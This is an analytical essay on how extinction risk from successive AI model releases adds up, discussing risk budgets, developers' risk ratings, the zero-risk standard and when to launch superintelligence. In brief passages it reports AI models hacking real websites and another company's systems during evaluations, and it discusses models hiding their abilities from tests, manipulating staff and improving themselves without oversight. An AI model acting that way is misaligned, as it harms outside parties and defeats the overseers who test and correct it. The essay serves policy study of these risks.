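| Stage | Models per release | Hazard per model | Total for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 |
| Staff use | 2 | 4 in 100,000 | 8 in 100,000 |
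| Public use | 1 | 5 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |

Public use is the most dangerous stage for any one model, but it accounts for less than a quarter of the total risk. Over 300 releases, counting only public use gives a risk of 1.5%, while counting all three stages gives 6.7%. The table shows that a developer could reduce its apparent risk by releasing fewer of the models it builds. It doesn't prove that internal models are the main danger, because the gap between the two estimates would nearly disappear if training and staff use were almost harmless.

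A cancelled release causes a similar problem. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns. The decision avoided the risk of public use, but the company had already taken whatever risk came with training and testing the model.

Developers may not know how many exposures they have had. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times in one evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. If each of those runs counted as an exposure, the exposures in this evaluation alone would far outnumber the industry's releases for centuries to come, though most of the runs were surely harmless.

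### Three hundred releases

There is no standard count of frontier releases per year, partly because the frontier keeps moving and observers define it differently. As a rough upper guide, Stanford University's AI Index counted 58 notable AI models in 2024, of which 40 came from American institutions, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. "Notable" is a much wider category than "frontier" and includes models that nobody would expect to threaten humanity. At 58 a year, the world would reach 300 models in about five years. If only ten a year are close enough to the frontier to matter, reaching 300 would take 30 years.

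In the illustrative table below, the first column of results is based on an assumed 300 exposures, one per release. The second is based on 3,000, as there might be if developers trained ten models per release and every training run carried the same risk as a release.

| Hazard per exposure | Total risk, 300 exposures | Total risk, 3,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% |
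| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

Each total in the table assumes a constant hazard, p, which would overstate the danger if many models share one flaw and understate it if each new model is more dangerous than the last. The number of releases deserves some care, but most of the uncertainty in the total comes from p. Going from 200 to 300 releases raises the total by at most half, while raising p from one in a million to one in a thousand raises it nearly a thousandfold.

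### What developers say about the hazard

Developers describe p in words rather than numbers. Anthropic has rated the danger from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, three times in less than a year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating in February 2026 was almost the same, and in August the company raised it to "low".

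| Report | Rating | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Mainly Claude Opus 4, as of summer 2025 |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | The whole company, with a focus on Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Low | The company's models as of mid-July, including Model 2 |

Readers can't put a rating of "very low" into the compounding formula, because in ordinary English it could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. Suppose Anthropic publishes three such reports a year for ten years, and each rates a fresh risk as "very low". The total risk would be about 3% under the first meaning and 0.003% under the second. Bowman and colleagues add that they are describing the risk as they see it, not arguing that it is below any level fixed in advance.

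The ratings do not refer to extinction either. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. People could recover from some of those. The February rating is also less direct, because it concerns sabotage that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic prioritises sabotage that could increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more.

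An assessor would therefore need several more numbers to turn a rating into a hazard of extinction. Suppose there is a 1% chance of sabotage, and sabotage would raise the probability of a later catastrophe from 2% to 3%. The sabotage risk then adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe. If one such catastrophe in ten would kill everyone, it adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of extinction. An assessor who used the 1% as p would overstate the hazard by a factor of 1,000.

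The August rating may measure expected harm rather than probability. According to thezvi, Anthropic defines this risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned computation after accounting for safeguards. That quantity combines a harm's likelihood and severity, so a small chance of extinction and a larger chance of a lesser catastrophe could receive the same rating.

It is also unclear how much the risk rose between February and August. Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, the company's detailed claims still implied a "very low" risk, and it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Both explanations can be true, since the incidents gave Anthropic a reason to doubt its claims. Greater uncertainty that puts more weight on high hazards should also raise the average estimate, but nobody outside the company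 can tell whether that average rose by a tenth or tenfold.

OpenAI's published rules have the same gap. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it doesn't give a probability for that phrase. The severe harms the framework covers start at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses from one incident. Fifty deaths are about one in every 160 million people alive, so the chance of harm on that scale is almost no help in estimating the chance of extinction. The company sorts models into tiers by capability, and most of its loss-of-control tiers are still exploratory.

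It is fair for developers to describe the risk in words, because none has a record of extinctions from which to calculate a rate, and a figure such as one in 40,000 would suggest knowledge that nobody has. But a developer could also honestly give a range, such as a yearly extinction risk from its models of between one in a million and one in a thousand. Readers could then at least see which end of the range worried them.

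### Dividing a risk budget

If people did have numbers, they could work backwards from a risk budget. Let B be the ceiling on total risk and n the number of equal exposures that have to share it. Setting the survival probability (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − B gives

p = 1 − (1 − B)^(1/n) ≈ B/n

A total risk budget of 1% over 100 equal exposures limits each one to a risk of about one in 10,000. Over 300 exposures the limit is about one in 30,000, and over 3,000 it is about one in 300,000. Dividing the budget by the number of exposures gives a slightly stricter limit than the exact formula, so division is enough in practice.

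The shares can differ. Of the same hundred exposures, ten might be new generations of models and ninety smaller steps. Planners could give half the budget to the ten, allowing each a risk of 1 in 2,000, and half to the ninety, allowing each a risk of 1 in 18,000. This would make sense if a new generation offers larger benefits than a smaller step and is harder to make safe.

This method requires a forecast of n, the number of exposures. If planners expect 100 exposures and there are 300, a hazard of one in ten thousand per exposure produces a total risk of 3%, three times the ceiling. Planners can avoid the forecast by giving each new exposure half of the remaining risk budget, but the allowances shrink quickly. The twentieth exposure would get about one in 100 million, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that a new kind of AI meets that limit.

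The budget also has to cover every developer, because extinction caused by one company's model would kill everyone. Suppose five developers plan twenty exposures each. If they split a 1% budget equally, each gets 0.2%. If each adopts its own 1% budget and keeps to it, the total risk can still reach 4.9%. A sixth developer would either raise the total or reduce the other five developers' shares.

So the group sharing the budget would have to include every organisation able to train a frontier model, in China as well as the United States. Governments that build their own models would need a share, and so would developers who publish their models' files, since other people can then modify the models. Somebody would also have to record exposures the public never sees, such as Anthropic's use of Model 2.

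Competition makes such an agreement hard to reach and easy to break. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary, describes OpenAI's argument that a lab which holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. The company proposes limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities and requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each new threshold. Labs would then share the burden of caution, but the proposal limits what models can do and doesn't set a risk budget. It also leaves open where the thresholds lie and how a developer would meet them.

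Developers would also have to agree on which risks to count against each of them. Anthropic assesses both the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems and the risk the whole industry would pose if everyone had similar models and practices. A risk budget could fail if every developer reported only the added risk. Suppose five companies sell models that would each give a terrorist group the same help, and the chance of that help leading to extinction is one in a thousand. If one company withdrew its model, the group would use another, so each company can truthfully report that its own model adds almost no risk. The sum of the five reported risks would then be far below the actual risk of one in a thousand.

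Every developer would also gain by underestimating its own hazard. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt its roll-out but said that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. thezvi expects any leading developer to change or work around its threshold when a model crosses it but seems harmless. A budget needs an assessor who can refuse a release and who estimates every company's hazard on the same scale.

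### Limits for airliners and reactors

Aviation and nuclear power already divide up small risks of disaster. OpenAI cites both as examples of the rigour it would like for AI, but says AI may not reach it because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. American and European aviation regulators require that any single failure condition that could destroy an airliner have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

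The European guidance derives that number by dividing up a total allowed risk. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of such accidents. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so they set a ceiling of one in ten million per hour for all system faults together. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion per hour. They called the figure of a hundred arbitrary, but it let engineers work on one system at a time.

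The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission measures risk per reactor-year, with benchmarks of one in 10,000 for core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. If the world's roughly 400 reactors were all exactly at the first benchmark, we would expect one damaged core every 25 years.

These limits apply to losses that the rest of the world survives. If airliners fly fifty million hours a year, the ceiling of one in ten million per hour allows five serious accidents from system faults every year. After each one, the other aircraft would remain, and investigators could find the fault and have it fixed across the fleet. The reactor accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima likewise led operators elsewhere to change their equipment and training.

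The same limits would be far too lax if they applied to extinctions instead of crashes. At five expected extinctions a year, humanity would face a 50% chance of extinction within about seven weeks. With four hundred facilities, each with a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone, it would face a 50% chance within about 17 years.

At the stricter rate of one in a billion per hour, a single AI system running all year would carry an extinction risk of about one in 114,000. But developers run many copies of a model at once. If a million copies each carried that risk independently, the expected number of fatal failures would be almost nine a year. The real figure could be far lower because copies of one model share most of their flaws. An hourly limit would still have to specify whether it applied to each copy or to all of them together.

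Regulators also had accidents to learn from when they set their limits, and they can check later whether the losses match those limits. A country with too many crashes can tighten its rules, but nobody could correct a limit on extinction risk that way.

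## Whether each AI release must carry zero extinction risk

Under the zero per-release standard, no new AI model may add any extinction risk. The standard is appealing because nobody could correct a limit that proved too loose. The best case for it rests more on doubts about whether people would keep to any other limit than on how repeated risks add up.

### A line that can always be postponed

*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues roughly as follows:

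1. If people keep accepting risks of extinction, humanity will almost certainly die out.
2. So at some point they have to draw a line and accept no more.
3. If they plan to draw it later, somebody can persuade them to move it when the time comes, and then to move it again.
4. If they keep moving it, humanity almost certainly dies out after all.
5. So they have to draw it now.

Taleb and colleagues say that a reason for accepting one small risk is also a reason for accepting the next. The post applies this to promises to stop. If an official decides to allow only ten more releases, she will hear the same case for the eleventh as she heard for the first, because the eleventh model will also be useful and its risk will look just as small.

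The post compares the benefits of AI to prize money in a game of Russian roulette that pays a million dollars for each of a hundred pulls. The player's chance of surviving all hundred pulls is about one in 83 million, and a larger prize doesn't improve it. The post also argues for drawing the line before AI becomes dangerous, because nobody knows which model will be the first able to cause extinction.

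No institution can currently make developers share a risk budget, and no company wants to stop alone. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, has accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies would all like to disarm. He says none can do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief executive.

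Developers also have reasons to prefer low estimates of the danger. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) lists several motives for continuing development, including market incentives, confidence that the company can handle the problem, and the belief that humanity is better off if this company builds superintelligence first. Häggström thinks the companies' leaders are aware of the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put it at 10 to 25%.

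A limit on total extinction risk can fail even if every company respects it, because a company could easily apply it to each model separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in 2023 that he would accept up to a 2% total chance of extinction from continued AI development, which he called his Faust parameter. Häggström warns that if 2% were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude or Gemini. At 2% each, extinction becomes more likely than not with the 35th release. For the total across 35 releases to stay at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700. A limit of zero would make this mistake harmless, because the total would stay at zero however many models were released.

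### Errors in tiny estimates

A developer might answer that its models are so safe that the total hardly matters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a tiny estimate deserves suspicion. When a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

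P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that both happen is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own estimate of one in a billion, so if the catastrophe happened, a mistake in the report would be by far the most likely explanation.

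A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is a fairly optimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Experts also make mistakes when they know the stakes are high. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen because they had overlooked how much one form of lithium would contribute, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

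Particle colliders provide the closest precedent for AI, since physicists had to judge in advance whether an experiment could destroy the earth. One analysis put the chance that a collider in New York would produce a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about thirty steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on collider safety spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. Such a figure is almost useless as an estimate of the actual danger, because a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is far more likely.

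An estimate can be too high or too low, but one close to zero can be too high by only a tiny amount. If developers released 300 models and estimated the risk of each at one in a billion, the total would appear to be three in ten million. With the correction in the example, it would be about three in ten thousand. AI developers also lack tested theories like those physicists could rely on, so the chance that a safety argument about a new model is wrong may be much higher than one in a thousand.

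This is a strong reason to distrust reassuring numbers, but Ord and colleagues do not conclude that every activity with some risk is forbidden. Independent arguments can make an estimate more reliable. A later study of the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments for its safety. The first was that any tiny black holes would decay at once. The second was that if they didn't decay, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, as a dangerous black hole would have to. The third was that even if they could, any black hole able to consume the earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still observe. If each of three independent arguments had a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three failed would be one in a million.

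Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. People do know of ways a highly capable AI might cause extinction, so its developer can't use the same argument to defend releasing it.

### Can people keep to a line?

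Running a fixed risk forever makes ruin certain. People could avoid this by stopping now, allowing only a limited number of releases, capping the total risk, or making each release safer than the last, fast enough that the risks have a finite sum. The post's answer would be that every option except stopping now relies on a promise about the future that people will break.

They may, but breaking a promise once doesn't mean breaking it forever. Imagine a government that allows ten releases, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction, and promises to stop for good afterwards. When the ten are over, companies lobby for another ten, and so on after every batch. The total risk depends on how often they succeed:

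| Chance that the government allows another batch each time | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 100% |

A government that gives in nine times out of ten still keeps the total at about 1%. Extinction is certain only if the government always gives in, or if refusing becomes harder and harder. Refusing could become harder if AI companies grow richer and people get used to taking the risk, but this is a political claim, and the post would need evidence for it.

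The post's argument also counts against its own conclusion, because a parliament that can raise a limit next year can also repeal a ban. Anyone who thinks governments can't keep to a limit set in the future needs to explain why they would keep to a ban passed now. If a ban has a 5% chance of repeal each year, it has about an even chance of being repealed within fourteen years, and developers could then release models more dangerous than today's.

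A reasonable explanation is that some rules are easier to maintain than others. "None" is simpler than "ten more", and inspectors can check whether a company has released a model far more easily than whether its risk was below one in 10,000. If a ban were adopted early, fewer people would have incomes that depended on breaking it. But simple, early rules generally have these advantages, and a law that allowed exactly ten more releases would be almost as easy to check.

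Delay can also become permanent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes someone who resolves to swim, finds the water cold, and keeps putting it off for another minute. Governments that had paused AI until it was safe enough might likewise keep postponing the launch. This could happen even if everyone's preferences were consistent, because the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, and others would replace them by the time they were old. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless a single company or an international body controlled the timing.

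A commitment to stop therefore answers the postponement argument only as far as somebody can enforce it. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems so they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. This would help outsiders notice a broken promise, but it wouldn't give them the power to stop a release.

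### Nobody can show that a risk is zero

The formula for errors in safety reports also applies to a claim that catastrophe is impossible. Such a claim sets the first term, the risk if the argument is sound, to zero, but doesn't change the second, the risk if the argument is flawed. To show that the total risk was zero, a developer would have to be certain that its argument had no flaw, or that catastrophe was impossible even if it did.

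Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop, accepts that the risk can't be literally zero. He writes that even crossing a street carries some chance of starting a global catastrophe, and points to the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo that led to the First World War. He wouldn't object to a new model with a one-in-10^30 chance of ending civilisation. He declines to name the highest risk he would accept, but says it is far above that number and far below the present danger, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

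Tests can't close the gap. Häggström gives three reasons:

- Developers can test a model in only a finite number of situations, and users go on discovering new abilities for months after a release, as they did with GPT-4.
- A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do, so developers can trust a good result only if they already know that the model won't deceive them.
- The tests themselves expose people to the model. If it is dangerously persuasive, it might manipulate the staff who are trying to find out how persuasive it is.

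A failed test can reveal a real danger even when a passed test proves little, so he is too harsh in calling the procedure largely circular and therefore, strictly speaking, useless. OpenAI, for example, learned something important about its controls when its models broke into another company's systems during an internal test. But he is right that no set of passed tests could establish a risk of zero.

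In practice, the zero standard would therefore ban every model capable enough for extinction to be a serious question. Some supporters want that, and a ban may be the right policy, but they should defend it as a ban and account for its consequences instead of presenting it as a test that a careful developer might pass. Other supporters may say they mean practically zero. They then have to choose a number, decide which exposures it covers and work out how the risk compounds over them, as with any other limit.

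A less demanding rule would make developers prove that the risk is small. Häggström argues for putting this burden on them, citing the first nuclear test in 1945. Some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and thought it very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test still went ahead. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it said that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that the risks needed more research. A zero-risk rule would have permanently forbidden both the test and the release, whereas a rule requiring proof of a small risk could have delayed them until the research was done.

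### The risks of not releasing

The post allows two exceptions to its rule. The first applies if AI reduces other dangers, such as nuclear war, by at least as much as it adds. The post describes this as unlikely to happen soon but worth investigating. The second applies if the alternative is worse than extinction. The post's example is China using AI to establish a repressive world government, a fear it attributes to American AI companies.

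With the first exception, the standard forbids only a net increase in extinction risk, so a model with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone could pass if it removed a two-in-10,000 chance of extinction from other causes. The same reasoning favoured building the asteroid deflection system. Under this standard, a reviewer has to estimate two small probabilities instead of one, and can exaggerate the benefit as easily as understate the danger.

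Rivals make the net increase even harder to judge. A company can say that if it holds back, a less careful competitor will release something worse. If five companies reason this way, all five release their models, and the world faces more danger than if none had. Häggström compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if they all cooperated. He thinks the dilemma explains the companies' behaviour but doesn't excuse it. He adds that China's leaders are unlikely to want to destroy the world any more than America's do.

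One commenter on the post objected to treating AI as another draw from an urn. The commenter argued that if developers succeeded in building a safe superintelligence, it would bring lasting safety, with no further draws. The danger would then be a one-time transition risk, and whether to accept it would depend entirely on the alternatives.

The objection is sound for a system that ends the series of risks, but it offers little support for earlier releases. GPT-4 didn't end the risk of nuclear war or engineered viruses, and neither have its successors. If 300 more models come out before one that makes the world safe, their risks still compound. Expecting a safe ending gives someone a reason to accept only the risks needed to reach it.

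The commenter didn't think the hope of a safe ending justified haste either. Apart from AI, the commenter could imagine only advanced biotechnology plausibly causing literal extinction, and thought it was probably many decades away. The commenter therefore favoured a coordinated global pause lasting at least that long, with vigorous AI safety research in the meantime. As McAleese argued, delay tends to reduce the total risk when AI is more dangerous than everything else combined. For example, if the risk from AI would drop from 10% to 1% over a century, and other causes had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in that time, waiting would cut the total risk from 10% to about 1.1%.

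This depends on the pause working as intended, and Bostrom lists many ways it might not. Work could continue in secret, in military programmes or in less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so AI would advance much more abruptly when the pause ended. The world would also remain exposed to misuse of the AI it already had, without better systems to help. An international agreement with effective inspections could avoid some of these problems, but Bostrom thinks a pause of this kind would be the most likely to become permanent, and that enforcing it might push the world toward totalitarianism.

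### When to launch superintelligence

In the same paper, Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He thinks a better comparison is with a patient who has severe heart disease and can either have a dangerous operation or wait for the disease to kill him. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human goals might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about forty years left on average. After a successful launch, he assumes, they would have the death rate of healthy twenty-year-olds for the rest of their lives and could expect about 1,400 more years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

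(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only twenty years to people's lives, x would have to be below one third.

Bostrom then allows for waiting, which gives researchers time to make AI safer while people continue to die of other causes. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let r be the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. His formula implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). At that point, another year of research would save no more expected life than ordinary deaths would take away. If the risk starts at 50%, the results are:

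| Yearly reduction in the risk | Launch when the risk is at or below | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

An early launch makes more sense when safety research is slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough. Bostrom also considers cases where people care less about the distant future, and where research speeds up once the finished system is available to study. He usually recommends developing the system quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely.

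These results count only the interests of people now alive. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that this is the correct approach or the one he would endorse all things considered. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the restriction alarming in a paper that policymakers might take literally, because it leaves out future generations and most of what people actually want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept a 95% chance, or even a 1% chance, of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban, but Häggström thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

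If future generations count fully, waiting does much less harm. Ordinary deaths don't end humanity, so the main danger of delay is that something else causes extinction first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs that background risk against the risk of launching. Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and that a successful launch would remove the background risk completely. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity is most likely to survive if it waits 38 years, until the launch risk is about 0.9%. With a background risk of one in a million a year, it should wait about a century, until the launch risk is roughly one in 105,000. Safety research would have to keep reducing the launch risk at the same rate all that time, which Bostrom considers unlikely.

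People who share the LessWrong commenter's view of other dangers can therefore use this kind of model to defend a very long pause. But as long as waiting carries some risk, the best level of risk to launch at is above zero. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more risk, so better safety techniques might tempt them to launch sooner and would not always reduce the total risk.

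### Standards above zero

Russell has proposed that the danger from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar threats. He said humanity would probably regard a risk of around one in 100 million per year as reasonable, and he saw nothing in what company heads and other experts say to suggest that the actual risk is anywhere near that low. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes these views from his testimony of 2 December 2025, given before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

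Under Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year, the chance of extinction would be about one in a million over a century and would take 69 million years to reach 50%. The lower end of Amodei's range, 10%, is a hundred thousand times that one-century risk. The limit is extremely strict, though it still permits a risk equivalent to an average of eighty deaths a year among the people now alive.

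Comparing AI risk with natural risks doesn't give a single limit. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact, which would support a limit ten times stricter than Russell's. The upper bound of one in 870,000 a year for all natural causes would support a limit more than a hundred times looser than Russell's. It is also unclear why people should accept a risk they can avoid just because nature imposes one of the same size.

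The next table spreads several limits equally over 300 releases in ten years:

| Limit | Risk allowed per release | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Zero per release | 0 | 0 |
| Russell's yearly limit | 1 in 3 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| 2% for all releases together | 1 in 15,000 | 2% |
| 2% for each release | 1 in 50 | 99.8% |

A developer would find it very hard to show that a powerful model met Russell's limit. Even if a whole year's releases relied on one safety argument with only a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of extinction if it were wrong would have to be below one in 100,000. A model too weak to do much harm might meet that condition, but it is hard to believe that a system able to overpower humanity would meet it if its makers had misjudged it. Russell's limit might therefore allow some releases and block others, whereas nobody could show that any model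 met a limit of zero.

Another approach is to restrict what AI can do, without estimating the probability of extinction. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) attributes one such proposal, for agreed limits on ability, to OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. These limits would reduce the second term in the formula for errors, because a model that can't overpower people is unlikely to cause extinction even if the argument for its safety is wrong.

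The companies would need a common measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. It quotes a METR employee who wasn't sure perplexity was exactly right but preferred it to measuring computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing.

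Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses much of what makes the model capable. Companies could also game it. And a limit on the first stage would encourage them to put more effort into the second, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore pose very different dangers.

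The limits are also meant to move, which is the danger raised in the postponement argument, but they should move only after developers have met a condition, such as being able to understand and monitor their models well enough. The protection this gives depends on how strict the conditions are. If each step carried a 0.1% risk of extinction, the total risk over fifty steps would be nearly 5%. If the conditions became strict enough that each step carried half the risk of the one before, starting from 0.1%, the total would stay below 0.2% however many steps followed.

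Someone would also have to check the conditions before each step, and AI may make that harder. Kaplan most wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build more capable successors on their own. Anthropic proposes tracking how much of its AI research AI systems do and how well people oversee that work. Without oversight, a system could pass several limits before anyone decided whether it was safe to pass the first.
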